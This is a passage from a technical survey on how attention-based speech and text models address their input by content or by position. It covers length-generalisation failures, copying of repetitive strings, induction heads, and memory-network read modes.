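On ordinary recordings, the change made little difference. Test error fell from 18.7% to 18.0%, while error on the development set rose slightly, from 15.9% to 16.1%. Chorowski and colleagues also tried smoothing, which replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that cannot exceed 1, so that a single frame is less likely to dominate the read. With both changes, test error was 17.6%.

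With attention limited to a window around the previous read, both location-aware models could transcribe long recordings of up to 11 joined utterances, with an error of about 20% when the window was wide. The baseline failed on long recordings even with a narrow window. All three models had the same kind of encoder, so the baseline's failure was not simply due to its encoder handling long recordings badly.

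The location-aware model also struggled with long recordings. Without a window or similar help, it could align recordings of up to about 200 phonemes but almost none that were longer. Chorowski and colleagues attributed this to the many irrelevant frames, each of which takes a little attention weight. For example, if the right frame scores 8 and all others score 0, the right frame gets a weight of 0.86 among 500 others but only 0.37 among 5,000. Sharpening the weights, for instance by keeping only the highest ones, helped the location-aware model find proper alignments but did little for the baseline. The models' different error patterns and responses to sharpening showed that they failed on long inputs for different reasons.

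### The same comparison in speech synthesis

In speech synthesis the source is text and the output is sound. Battenberg, Skerry-Ryan and colleagues (2019), in *Location-Relative Attention Mechanisms for Robust Long-Form Speech Synthesis*, compared several kinds of attention inside one synthesis system, Tacotron, and kept the rest of the system the same. Besides content-based and location-aware attention, they tested two location-relative kinds, which never compare the decoder's state with the stored states. One places a few bell-shaped curves over the text and moves the centre of each forward at every step:

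$$\mu_i = \mu_{i-1} + \Delta_i$$

The network computes the step $\Delta_i$ from the decoder's state. The other kind, dynamic convolution attention, keeps the filters over the previous weights, adds filters that vary with the decoder's state, and allows only forward movement.

The researchers trained models on two voices, one with utterances of up to 5 seconds and the other up to 10 seconds. The test texts were 1,034 passages from two chapters of the Harry Potter novels, from 58 to 1,648 characters long. A speech recogniser transcribed the synthetic speech, and the researchers counted the characters that differed from the original text.

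| Attention | What determines the weights | Where errors rose sharply |
|---|---|---|
| Content-based | Decoder state and stored states | Just past the longest training utterance |
| Location-aware | The same, plus previous weights | About three times that length |
| Dynamic convolution | Decoder state and previous weights | Nowhere in the tested range |
| Moving curves | Decoder state and previous centres | Nowhere in the tested range |

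As in speech recognition, content-based attention worked adequately on ordinary sentences. Listeners rated its naturalness at 4.07 and 4.19 out of 5 for the two voices, compared with about 4.3 for the other attention mechanisms. Its ratings were lower because it occasionally failed catastrophically.

Longer texts contain more repeated sounds, so a pure content matcher should get gradually worse as texts lengthen, with no special reason to break down at the longest training length. The limit was higher for the voice with longer training utterances, which suggests that the content-based models had learned something specific to those lengths. Location-relative attention succeeded on long texts, so the rest of the system could handle them. But Battenberg and colleagues did not examine how the content-based models found their place in the text, so these results are weaker evidence of position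 tracking than the 2015 alignments are.

Transformers have similar trouble. Battenberg, Skerry-Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust and Unbounded Length Generalization in Autoregressive Transformer-Based Text-to-Speech*, trained a synthesiser with ordinary cross-attention on utterances of up to 9.6 seconds. Soon after the output exceeded that length, the model began to drop or repeat whole clauses and sometimes babbled. Their remedy, Very Attentive Tacotron, computes a position $p_i$ in the text that can only move forward, and adds a learned bias $\beta$ for each place's distance from it:

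$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{L}} + \beta(p_i - j)$$

Here $q_i$ is the query, $k_j$ is the key, and $L$ is their length. Each attention head has its own version of the bias. The new model worked on all the lengths tested, up to about 90 seconds.

Another test used 27 phrases in which a word occurred one to nine times in a row. The new model made no mistakes, while the ordinary Transformer got 14 phrases wrong, even when the speech was shorter than the training limit. In one case it said a word 52 times instead of nine. An accurate position tracker would have handled these phrases, so a breakdown at the training length is not enough to show that a model tracks position accurately. However, most of the errors were off by one, which an approximate tracker could also produce.

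### Removing position cues without changing the length

In all these experiments, a longer input changes many things at once. Swietojanski, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Segmental Attention Decoding With Long Form Acoustic Encodings*, removed position cues while keeping the length the same. In their speech recogniser at Apple, each state of the Transformer-based encoder depends on up to 11.52 seconds of earlier sound and 0.96 seconds of later sound. The decoder reads the states by cross-attention, which has no information about their order unless the states encode it.

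Developers usually cut recordings into segments before encoding them. Frames near a cut then have less surrounding sound, which leaves a recognisable trace in their states that the decoder can use as a landmark. Swietojanski and colleagues instead encoded the continuous recording and then gave the decoder only the states for the same segment. The words and length were the same, but the states at the segment's edges no longer had this trace.

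The table gives word error rates on recorded talks. They can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors.

| Training | Segment cut before encoding | Segment cut after encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary segments | 5.1% | 295% |
| Joined segments | 4.9% | 295% |
| Joined segments, with surrounding sound | 4.9% | 40.3% |
| Joined segments, with position codes | 5.0% | 145% |
| All three changes | 4.9% | 5.0% |

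Training on joined segments of up to two and a half minutes did not help, so the cause was not a lack of long training examples. Adding an explicit position code to each state helped only partly. Swietojanski and colleagues suggest that the model still relied on the landmarks because they were easier to learn than the codes. When training also included surrounding sound, which removed the landmarks, the model learned to use the codes and the problem disappeared.

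This is the most direct evidence that a cross-attention recogniser can depend on position cues that nobody deliberately gave it. It also fits the idea that the 2015 baseline used the two ends of the recording. The 295% figure overstates the loss of position because the decoder often failed to stop and transcribed the same passages repeatedly. The original model's error fell to 14.5% when a second recogniser helped guide the decoding. The decoder may have used the edges to determine when to stop as well as where it was.

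### Length failures with other causes

Some speech models fail on long recordings even though they have no addressing strategy that could break. The RNN transducer, for example, goes through the frames in order and never searches the source. Narayanan, Prabhavalkar and colleagues (2019), in *Recognizing long-form speech using streaming end-to-end models*, found that transducers trained on short utterances did badly on long ones. They cut the error on an artificial long-form test by 67% by manipulating the recurrent state in training to simulate longer audio. A recurrent state that drifts outside its usual range may therefore cause length failure by itself.

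Recognisers based on connectionist temporal classification (CTC) label each frame directly and have no cross-attention either. In *DirectSpeech2LLM* (2026), a CTC model's error rose from 0.62% on one-minute recordings to 12.37% on 20-minute ones. *From Monolingual to Multilingual* (2026) also reports worse results from CTC models on joined utterances. In *Aligner-Encoders* (2025), the encoder itself lines up the speech with the text. When given a recording 1.5 times longer than any in training, it aligned only part of the speech, and the disruption began several layers before the alignment step.

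Attention does seem to add its own difficulty. Chiu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *A comparison of end-to-end models for long-form speech recognition*, found transducers much more robust on long recordings than attention-based models. The attention-based models improved greatly when the researchers made attention move only forward and split the recordings into overlapping segments. In *Monotonic segmental attention for automatic speech recognition* (2022), a model that processes one segment at a time also performed much better on joined utterances than one that attends to the whole recording.

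Splitting a recording, however, would help both a model whose position tracker saturates and one whose encoder produces poor states for long inputs, so an improvement does not show which problem the model has. Raisi and Zelek (2026), in *Out-of-Length Scene Text Recognition*, found the second problem in a model that reads text from photographs. They tested wider images and longer outputs separately, and found that image width was the main difficulty. Rescaling the encoder's position codes reduced the character error by at most 2 to 4 percentage points, and they concluded that most of the damage was to the visual representation itself. Cutting the images into overlapping pieces still raised word accuracy from near zero to about 43%.

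Lengthening a recording by repeating an utterance also makes it more repetitive, which is another confound. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition, Not Length*, separated the two effects in speech synthesis by pairing sentences such as "The dog was very very very big" with sentences of equal length that used different words. When the repeated word occurred at least six times, six models produced it the right number of times in 18.2% of cases, compared with 94.3% for the controls. Most of these models do not use cross-attention, so the result is weak evidence about how models that do use it track their place in the input. But it shows why Chorowski and colleagues needed recordings made from different utterances as well as repeated ones.

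Whisper, a widely used recogniser that has cross-attention, also struggles with repetition. Borodin and colleagues gave its large-v3 version recordings containing 4 to 32 copies of a clip. It returned no transcript in 60 of 108 trials, and in the others it typically reported a quarter of the copies. A CTC recogniser usually counted them correctly. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, measured the opposite error, extra copies, on 1,440 clips. For large-v3, the 95th percentile of the ratio of written to spoken repetitions was 1.00, so it rarely added any. For the turbo version, which has four decoder layers instead of 32, the figure was 18.3. These counts can't show whether the extra copies come from misplaced reads or from the decoder's tendencies as a language model, but interventions inside the network can help distinguish the two. In *Beyond Transcription* (2025),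 altering one cross-attention head in Whisper reduced repetitive output by 78.1%.

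## Tests with repeated fragments: copying by matching the last few tokens

Lengthening a recording disturbs whatever a model uses to track its position. Putting the same fragment into the source twice disturbs matching by content instead, and leaves position tracking alone. A model that tracks its position should handle the repetition, while a model that matches the last few tokens should be unable to determine which copy to continue from when the fragment ends.

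In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) ran this test on a Transformer that copied strings of random letters. They also proved that a small Transformer can copy very long strings without a position counter. Their Transformers were decoder-only, so the source and the copy formed one sequence, and the model read the source by self-attention.

### Copying without a counter

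The algorithm is the context matching from section 1, with a fixed amount of context. The model always looks up the last n tokens it has written, which form an n-gram. For the source "p a b q a b r" in section 1, n = 3 was enough and n = 2 was not.

A Transformer needs two layers to copy this way. The first gives each position a hash, which is a vector that represents the last n tokens. In the second, the newest output position searches the source for the same hash and retrieves the token after it. An n-gram has the same hash wherever it occurs, so the model doesn't have to keep count of how much it has copied.

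The model does need the order of the last few tokens, because "s a" and "a s" must have different hashes. Jelassi and colleagues encoded this order with a position scheme they named Hard-ALiBi. It restricts some attention heads to the last few tokens, with a different limit for each head, and gives the remaining heads no position information. If one head attends only to the latest token and another averages the latest two, their combined outputs determine which token came first. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) has a similar two-layer construction in which each first-layer head retrieves the token a fixed number of places back, regardless of content. So even a model that locates its place in the source purely by content uses position to build the fragment it matches.

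The algorithm goes wrong only if the source contains the same n-gram twice. Jelassi and colleagues proved that for every n there is a two-layer Transformer whose copying error is below the probability of such a repeat, for source lengths $L$ between $2n$ and $D^n$, where $D$ is the number of different tokens. The dimension of its vectors grows only in proportion to $n \log D$. If the tokens are uniformly random, the probability of a repeat has a simple bound:

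$$p_{n\text{-gram}} < L^2 D^{-n}$$

The bound holds because any two places match with probability $D^{-n}$ and there are fewer than $L^2$ pairs of places. For 300 random letters from an alphabet of 26, the bound is $90{,}000/456{,}976$, or about 0.20, with n = 4, and $90{,}000/11{,}881{,}376$, or about 0.008, with n = 5. The true probabilities are roughly half as large, because there are only about $L^2/2$ pairs. A copier that matches on five letters can therefore copy more than 99% of such strings without error.

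This depends heavily on the alphabet. With only two symbols, the bound for 300 tokens does not fall below 0.01 until n reaches 24.

### Planting a duplicate

To test whether a trained model used this algorithm, Jelassi and colleagues gave new random strings to a Hard-ALiBi Transformer that had learned to copy such strings. In each string, they overwrote one n-gram with another from the same string, so the same fragment appeared twice, usually followed by a different letter each time. Accuracy stayed about the same for fragments of up to four letters and began to fall at five. On the copying task, the model's accuracy also matched that of a program that copies by matching exactly five letters.

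A model that uses only the fragment predicts the same next letter both times, so at least one prediction must be wrong. Planting the fragment also leaves the length and alphabet unchanged, which avoids the main confound in the speech experiments. This is good evidence that this model located its position in the source by matching about five letters.

After training on strings of up to 50 tokens, the Hard-ALiBi model also copied strings of up to 1,000 tokens almost perfectly. A five-letter matcher should do about as well, since the bound puts the chance of any five-letter sequence repeating in 1,000 random letters below 9%. The accuracy of transformers with other position schemes declined gradually as strings got longer, and the one with rotary encoding did much worse than the others. Two kinds of recurrent model dropped to zero accuracy almost immediately.

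On its own, the result on long strings would be weak evidence for matching, because a model that always moves one position forward from its last read would also be unaffected by length. The planted duplicates distinguish between these two explanations.

### Other position schemes and other training data

Jelassi and colleagues chose Hard-ALiBi because it suits the n-gram algorithm. Its restricted heads provide the order of the last few tokens, while its other heads get little information about the positions of earlier tokens. The duplicate test therefore shows that a model designed for the algorithm can learn it, but a model with another position scheme might do something else.

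In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared five schemes in six-layer Transformers that were otherwise alike. They trained the models on strings of up to 2,000 letters, most of them repetitive, and tested them on three kinds of string close to the maximum length: random letters, blocks of a single letter averaging about 100 letters each, and one letter repeated throughout. At each step the model received the correct copy so far. A string counted as correct only if every prediction was right, including the marker that ends the copy. The table gives averages over three training runs.

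| Position scheme | Random letters | Blocks of one letter | One letter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-ALiBi | 100% | 21.5% | 5.6% |
| ALiBi (attention penalty grows with distance) | 99.7% | 92.7% | 12.2% |
| Rotary encoding | 97.2% | 80.9% | 25.7% |
| Sine and cosine codes | 96.9% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| No position encoding | 75.0% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Four of the five models copied random letters almost perfectly, so that column gives little evidence of how they did it. The second column is more informative because the last five letters in the middle of a block of 100 b's are always b, and matching them cannot determine when the block should end. The Hard-ALiBi model mostly failed here, as a model that matched only the last few letters would. The ALiBi and rotary models usually succeeded, so they must have used something more than a short match. They may not have tracked their position in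 the whole string, since counting from the start of the current block would be enough, much as CopyNet might count from the last known word.

When the string is one letter repeated, the only difficulty is stopping at the right point. No scheme did this well, and the rotary model's results varied widely between training runs, which its average doesn't show.

Training data matters as much as the position scheme. In *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers*, Friedman, Panigrahi and Chen (2024) trained Transformers to imitate ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that often repeats parts of the user's sentence. Each word was a single letter, and the segments to copy were at most 20 words long. The researchers varied how often the same n-grams recurred. Models trained with little repetition did much worse on repetitive data, but the model trained on the most repetitive data also did badly on less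 repetitive data. The model trained with a moderate amount of repetition generalised best.

Friedman and colleagues then compared matching by content with matching by position. For each output token, they measured the attention scores of two kinds of stored state: those that followed the same n-gram as the token due next but were in the wrong position, and those that were in the right position but followed a different n-gram. Models trained on less repetitive data gave higher scores to the matching content once at least three tokens matched. The model trained with moderate repetition gave higher scores to the right position even for the longest matches tested. All these models had the same architecture and no position encoding, so the difference came from the training data alone. However, the comparison used average attention scores in the last layer and did not test whether the state with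 the higher score determined the output.

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, found a related trade-off with strings of two symbols. After training on uniformly random strings of up to 100 tokens, their models copied new random strings perfectly but did badly on strings in which one symbol was much more common. Models trained on such unbalanced strings copied every type of string at the trained lengths but failed on longer ones. Repetitive training data seems to make a model rely less on short matches and more on position cues, which are less reliable at new lengths.

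A model that copies by position fails in a different way. Guo and colleagues built a two-layer Transformer whose first layer can record each token's distance from the marker that opens the source or the copy, but only as the remainders after dividing by 5, 7, 11 and 13. Places 3 and 5,008 have the same four remainders, because the product of the divisors is 5,005. After training on strings of up to 2,000 letters, the model copied all three kinds of string perfectly at those lengths and averaged at least 98% accuracy on each kind at lengths between 2,008 and 5,000. At 5,008, accuracy fell to 0.4% on random letters and 25% on blocks. The position code begins to repeat at that length but nothing about the letters changes, so the model was almost certainly using the code to find its place.

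### Induction heads

In trained language models, researchers usually attribute this kind of copying to induction heads. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) describes how this works on the sequence "a b c a b". A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends one place back at every position, so the state for c also records that b came before it. At the second b, the induction head attends to that state because its record matches the current token, and raises the probability of c as the next token. This is the n-gram algorithm with n = 1, and again it combines a fixed step with a match on content.

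The standard test for induction heads gives the model a random sequence twice in a row. For each token in the repeat, it measures how much each head attends to the token that followed the first occurrence. *What Survives the Reset* uses 128 random tokens and counts a head as an induction head if this attention averages more than 0.3, compared with about 0.008 by chance. But the correct token is always 127 places back, so a head that always attended to that distance would get a perfect score without matching anything. Varying the length of the sequence would distinguish such a head from one that matches tokens.

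The number of induction heads is also a poor guide to how well a model copies. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 induction heads on sequences of 128 tokens. Models with a separate component for copying had only four but copied random sequences better.

Disabling the heads gives stronger evidence. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) trained models to copy strings of distinct tokens either forwards or backwards. Copying backwards requires "anti-induction" heads, which find the current token in the source and retrieve the one before it. When the researchers disabled the induction heads in models fine-tuned for the task, forward copying fell to zero and backward copying was unaffected. Disabling the anti-induction heads had the opposite effect. Pretrained models without this fine-tuning showed the same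 pattern less strongly. The models therefore depend on these heads to copy strings of distinct tokens, but because no token repeats in such strings, the models never need position to choose between several matches.

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) found that small Transformers could copy strings longer than those in training if every token was different, but did badly if tokens repeated. Veitsman and colleagues later found the same in GPT-2, a pretrained language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on strings of up to 100 tokens and tested it on strings of 101 to 200. Accuracy stayed perfect when every token was different but fell when tokens repeated, so pretraining on ordinary text had not removed the limitation.

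Veitsman and colleagues found that larger models (Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, with 7 to 70 billion parameters) copied strings of up to 50 tokens almost perfectly, whether or not tokens repeated. They then asked the models to copy paragraphs of about 500 tokens of randomised Lorem ipsum, a mock-Latin filler text. The models made occasional errors, almost all of which began at an ambiguous token, meaning one followed by different tokens in different parts of the text. A model that matches only the last token would make errors at exactly these tokens. But Lorem ipsum has a small vocabulary, so ambiguous tokens are probably common, and some errors would start at them by chance.

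### Matching tokens and matching meanings

Content can mean the identity of a token or the meaning of a word, and language models copy by both. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) tested four language models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters for both kinds of copying. They took an attention head's output from a prompt containing a repeated sequence and inserted it into a run on a prompt whose first half had been replaced. If this made the next random token more likely, the head was copying single tokens. If it made a later token of a multi-token word more likely, the head was probably carrying the whole word. Ranking the heads by each effect gave two lists with little overlap. Token-copying heads tend to attend to the next token to be copied, and word-copying heads to the last token of the next word.

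Feucht and colleagues then disabled each group while the models processed word lists. Without the token-level heads, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy lists of random tokens, but it could still translate words and copy English words. Without the word-level heads, it got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but copied random tokens as well as before. Two of the other three models behaved similarly, and the results for the fourth, Pythia, were less clear. With 32 token-level heads disabled, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop in a shorter, equivalent form.

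Copying random tokens therefore requires neither meaning nor counting. This makes CopyNet's copying of unknown words still weaker evidence that it tracks position. Correct copies of ordinary English are even less informative, since Llama-2-7b could produce them with either group of heads disabled.

In ordinary text, models also use more than the last few tokens to choose between earlier occurrences of a token. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) studied heads that pick out an earlier occurrence of the current token and measured how much their choice helps predict what comes next. Four simpler rules that used only the text, including one that picks the longest match with the preceding tokens, gave 53% to 60% of that benefit. The rest came from content that exact matching misses. A duplicate test on random letters cannot detect the use of such content, because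 random letters have no wider content to match.

### Current models on repetitive text

Strong language models still make mistakes when they copy repetitive strings. Wen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro by repeating a short block of two symbols until it filled 1,000 tokens, then flipping some tokens at random. The more blocks stayed intact, the less often the models copied the string exactly. This held for all three models and every block length tested. Since the total length was fixed, the repetition probably caused the errors.

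In a similar test, Guo and colleagues found that such models copied random letters almost flawlessly but often failed on long runs of one letter. When asked to copy 300 b's, Qwen3.5 produced 79,984 characters. On other repetitive strings it stopped early, and 112 times it returned nothing. A model that has lost count would be expected to keep writing b's. They proved that this must happen in some Transformers with limited numerical precision, if their only position information is an attention bias that levels off with distance. After enough identical tokens, adding another no longer changes the prediction, so a model that has written the right number of b's keeps going. The proof does not cover rotary encoding, and reading from the wrong position would not easily explain the empty answers.

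Results on real documents give mixed support to the idea that repetition causes copying errors. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) measured how often models reproduced a passage exactly. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so for 56% of passages from contracts, 77% from literature and 97% from code. Contracts reuse a lot of wording, so their low score fits the idea, but code also reuses a lot of wording and had the highest score.

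Copying can fail on long strings even when repetition is rare. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens. Accuracy stayed near 100% on somewhat longer strings, then dropped abruptly at a length that differed between models. An n-gram matcher's accuracy should instead decline gradually as repeats become more likely. The paper attributes the sudden drop to a general limit on how many different sequences a Transformer of fixed size can produce, though a breakdown in position tracking could also explain it.

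Wen and colleagues conjecture that language models mix matching with position tracking. They proved that a two-layer Transformer with rotary encoding can copy strings of two symbols by position, so the models' preference for matching must come at least partly from training. Position is awkward to use in a decoder-only model because the distance from each output token back to the token it copies grows with the length of the source. The model must look back about 50 places for a 50-token source and about 500 for a 500-token source.

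An encoder-decoder Transformer with ordinary position codes doesn't have this problem. It numbers the source and the output separately, so the seventh output token and the seventh source token have the same code. Wen and colleagues gave decoder-only models a similar numbering by restarting the count at each line break and putting the copy on a new line. After training on strings of up to 100 tokens, one-layer models perfectly copied strings up to 1,000 times longer, including highly repetitive ones. Encoder-decoder models may therefore learn to copy by position more readily than the decoder-only experiments suggest.

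## Models with separate content and position addressing built in

In most of the models described so far, a single attention formula could address by content or by position, so researchers had to infer the strategy from the model's errors. An alternative is to build one part for content and another for position, and record how much the model uses each. Most such models date from 2014 to 2020. A separate position part clearly helps with long inputs, but a record of which part was active doesn't fully show how the model located its place in the source.

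### The Location Attender and the Mix Attender

In *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences*, Dubois, Dagan and colleagues (2019) built a separate mechanism for position, the Location Attender, because they expected that any position counter an encoder learned would fail on sources longer than those in training.

The Location Attender places a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve over the source and gives each state a weight that depends on the height of the curve at its place. Places count from 0 to $n-1$, and place $s$ has the relative position $s/(n-1)$. The first token is therefore always at 0 and the last at 1, however long the source is. At output step $t$ the weights are

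$$\lambda_{ts} \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\big(\frac{s}{n-1} - \mu_t\big)^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right)$$

where $\mu_t$ is the centre of the curve and $\sigma_t$ its width. At the minimum width, a neighbouring token gets at most about a thousandth of the central token's weight. The centre is a weighted sum of three building blocks:

$$\mu_t = \rho^{\text{prev}}_t\, \bar{\alpha}_{t-1} + \rho^{\text{step}}_t\, \frac{1}{n-1} + \rho^{\text{end}}_t \cdot 1$$

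The first block, $\bar{\alpha}_{t-1}$, is the average position of the previous read, the second is the distance between neighbouring tokens, and the third is a constant representing the end of the source. A small recurrent network computes the weights $\rho$ from the decoder's state. The first and third weights are gates between 0 and 1, and a staircase-shaped function pushes the second weight towards a whole number.

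In a source of 11 tokens, for example, one step is 0.1. To go to position 3, the model closes both gates and sets the step weight to 3, which puts the centre at 0.3. To move from position 4 to position 5, it opens the first gate and sets the step weight to 1, which puts the centre at 0.5. To read the last token, it opens only the third gate. The weights therefore show whether the model is addressing by absolute position or by step, which the tests with lengthened speech could not show.

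The Mix Attender combines this part with ordinary content attention, whose weights are $\gamma_t$:

$$\alpha_t = g_t\, \lambda_t + (1 - g_t)\, \gamma_t$$

The model computes the gate $g_t$, a number between 0 and 1, from the decoder's state. Location-aware speech attention mixes content and position information in a single score, so it has no gate value to record.

### Lookup tables

Dubois and colleagues tested these models on a task with a known correct place to read at every step. A lookup table turns each of the eight three-bit strings into another. The source gives a starting string and a list of tables, and the model must apply the tables in order and output every intermediate result. If table t1 turns 000 into 110 and table t2 turns 110 into 100, then given the source "000 t1 t2 ." the model should output 000, 110, 100 and an end marker.

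| Version | Source | Correct order of reading |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 000 t1 t2 . | Left to right |
| Reversed | t2 t1 000 . | From 000 leftwards to t2, then the full stop |
| Noisy start | 000 t6 t3 ! t1 t2 . | 000, then whatever follows the "!" |

The decoder can't search for the next table by name, because it gets that name only by reading the table. It has to find the table by its position or the surrounding tokens. It could, for example, look for a state that records the table it has just applied, but this is ambiguous when a table occurs twice. In the third version, the source contains 0 to 10 irrelevant tables before the "!", so the useful ones start at an unpredictable position.

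The researchers used six random tables and trained on about 10,000 sources with one to four tables each. They tested on new sources of up to four tables and on longer ones with five to nine. All the models had the same recurrent encoder and decoder and differed only in their attention.

### Accuracy and early stopping

Within the training lengths, the new models and the best baseline all reached 100% accuracy on the three versions. That baseline used the Transformer's attention score with sine and cosine position codes.

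On longer plain sources, the baseline's accuracy fell from 100% to 0% after three added tokens. The Location Attender did much better, but it often produced the end marker too soon, after otherwise correct output. Dubois and colleagues suggested that the decoder had learned to count its output steps and to expect the end once the count exceeded the lengths in training. If so, the model also carried position information outside the part built to handle it.

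*The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (Newman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2020) followed this up by training matched networks with and without end markers. On strings of nested brackets ten times longer than those in training, the networks trained without markers scored between 0.86 and 0.98 at choosing the right closing bracket, while those trained with markers scored between 0.60 and 0.68. The internal states of the networks trained with markers also varied more with position in the string, and moved outside their usual range on longer strings. The bracket networks had no source to read, so position information in a network's states may have developed to help it stop rather than find its place.

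The researchers found a similar advantage on SCAN, a task that turns commands such as "walk left twice" into sequences of actions. Networks trained without end markers did up to 40% better when the researchers chose the best place to end each output. The benefit was less consistent in German-to-English translation.

Early stopping also affected the Mix Attender. It outperformed every baseline on the reversed and noisy versions, but got at most 40% of sequences right with one extra table and 5% with two. Counting only the output before the end marker, it generalized well to longer noisy sources but only slightly to longer reversed ones, so early stopping doesn't fully explain its failure on reversed sources.

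Dubois and colleagues knew the correct places to attend to, so they could also measure how accurate the model's attention was. The table gives the mean squared error between the model's attention and the correct attention, averaged over the three versions. It covers only the steps before the end marker, so early stopping does not count as an error.

| Attention | Training lengths | One extra table | Three extra | Five extra |
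|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 3.1 | 8.4 | 22.2 | 34.8 |
| Dot product with a matrix | 3.1 | 4.6 | 7.9 | 12.4 |
| Scaled dot product | 5.3 | 6.3 | 10.2 | 15.4 |
| Transformer position codes | 2.8 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 13.9 |
| Relative position codes | 3.0 | 3.9 | 7.1 | 11.4 |
| Mix Attender | 2.1 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 6.7 |

The Mix Attender's error barely changed with one extra table, while additive attention's more than doubled. This is good evidence that the baselines read the wrong parts of longer sources. It is also consistent with their relying on position counters that worked only at familiar lengths, though content matching could also get worse if longer sources produced unfamiliar states.

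The first column shows that a model can answer perfectly even when its attention is imperfect. One reason is that a recurrent encoder's states contain information about earlier tokens, so reading one position too late may still give the decoder what it needs. Dubois and colleagues acknowledged that their measure penalises these late reads as heavily as early ones.

### What a gate value shows

Dubois and colleagues show one run in which the source had a noisy start and eight useful tables, twice the maximum in training. The model used location attention at the first step to read the starting string. For the next three steps the gate was close to 0, and the model used content attention to find the first table after the "!". It then returned to location attention. The gate on the previous read was open and the step weight was 1, so the model moved along the tables one at a time until it reached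 the full stop and produced the end marker.

This looks like the hybrid strategy that Gu and colleagues proposed for CopyNet, in which the model jumps to a place by content and then steps forward. The last phase is strong evidence for the stepping, because the Location Attender never compares its query with the stored states, so the model isn't matching content while the Location Attender dominates the read. Content still matters indirectly, because in this run the stepping began where the content search ended.

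The content phase is harder to interpret. Content attention can use any counter the encoder has put into the states, so a gate near 0 does not rule out position-based addressing. Dubois and colleagues noted that one content step should have been enough, but the model consistently took three. Each output requires a different part of the source, so content attention presumably moved along the source during the extra steps. It may have done so by matching the surrounding tokens or by using a counter, and the gate would have had the same value either way.

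The task provides better evidence that the model reads by content. The number of irrelevant tables varies at random, so no fixed position or step leads to the first useful one. A model that reliably finds that table must be using the "!", regardless of which part of the attention uses it.

The gate also never reached exactly 0 or 1, which Dubois and colleagues thought made it easier for the model to switch between content and location attention. If both put nearly all their weight on the same token, the decoder receives almost the same state at any gate value, and the model might work with only one of them. If they choose different tokens and the gate is at 0.1, the decoder receives a 9:1 blend of the two states, and the smaller part may still affect the output. To find out whether the model needs location attention at a given step, a researcher would have to force the gate to 0 and see whether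 the answer changes.

### Read modes in memory networks

The Neural Turing Machine learns to write to a memory as well as read from it. Graves and colleagues let it address memory by location, using shifts, because building this in "proved essential for some forms of generalisation". In one task, the network saw a list of items, each made of three vectors, and then had to return the item that followed a query item. They inferred from its memory use that the network stored a short summary at the end of each item. Given a query, it computed the same summary, found the match by content and shifted one place to reach the next item. A single read therefore used both content and position, which labelling the whole model as one or the other would hide.

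The successor to this machine, the Differentiable Neural Computer, replaced the shifts with links. Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016), in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, gave it a matrix $L$ whose entry $L[i,j]$ is close to 1 if the network wrote to row $i$ straight after row $j$. If $w_{t-1}$ are the weights of the previous read, $Lw_{t-1}$ moves them forward in the order of writing, and $L^\top w_{t-1}$ moves them back. Each new read mixes these two with a content lookup $c_t$:

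$$w_t = \pi_t^{b}\, L^\top w_{t-1} + \pi_t^{c}\, c_t + \pi_t^{f}\, L w_{t-1}$$

The three numbers $\pi$ sum to one and form the read mode. An encoder-decoder model stores its source states in order, so following a forward link would mean moving to the next state.

The researchers trained the network to follow routes on random maps and then tested it on part of the London Underground. The network first stored the connections between stations, then received a starting station and the lines to take. One of its two read heads followed forward links to retrieve the instructions in order, and the other used content lookup to find each connection. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to decode the lookup key. In their example, the key specified a connection without its destination, and the memory row it retrieved held the complete connection. The decoded key is better evidence than the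 read mode alone because it also identifies the content the network was looking up.

Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers*, found that the read mode used for copying depended on how well the links worked. Their network had to store a sequence of random vectors and repeat it, then do the same with more sequences until it had to reuse its memory. Each write adds some noise to the links, and the noise compounds when the network follows several links in a row. For example, if each link puts 0.8 of the weight on the right row, only about 0.17 remains there after eight links.

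Csordás and Schmidhuber compared two versions of the network on the same input. The first did not correct for blurred link weights. It used forward links slightly at the start of each repetition but otherwise relied almost entirely on content lookup. The second, which could sharpen the link weights as the Neural Turing Machine sharpens its focus, used the forward links for every block. Both versions had the same read modes available, so the task did not determine which mode the network used.

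The first network may have used its content mode to select vectors by position. Csordás and Schmidhuber thought that the network was probably looking up "a learned counter as a key". Such a lookup would use the content-based formula but select a vector by its position, like the position codes in section 1. They did not decode the keys to check this. When discussing another hypothesis about the keys, they noted that the keys and the written vectors are hard to interpret.

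The distinction between content and position addressing is even less clear in *Dynamic Neural Turing Machine* (2016), which gives each memory cell a learned address vector. A lookup that matches this vector selects that cell regardless of what it currently holds.

### Models that point to whole spans

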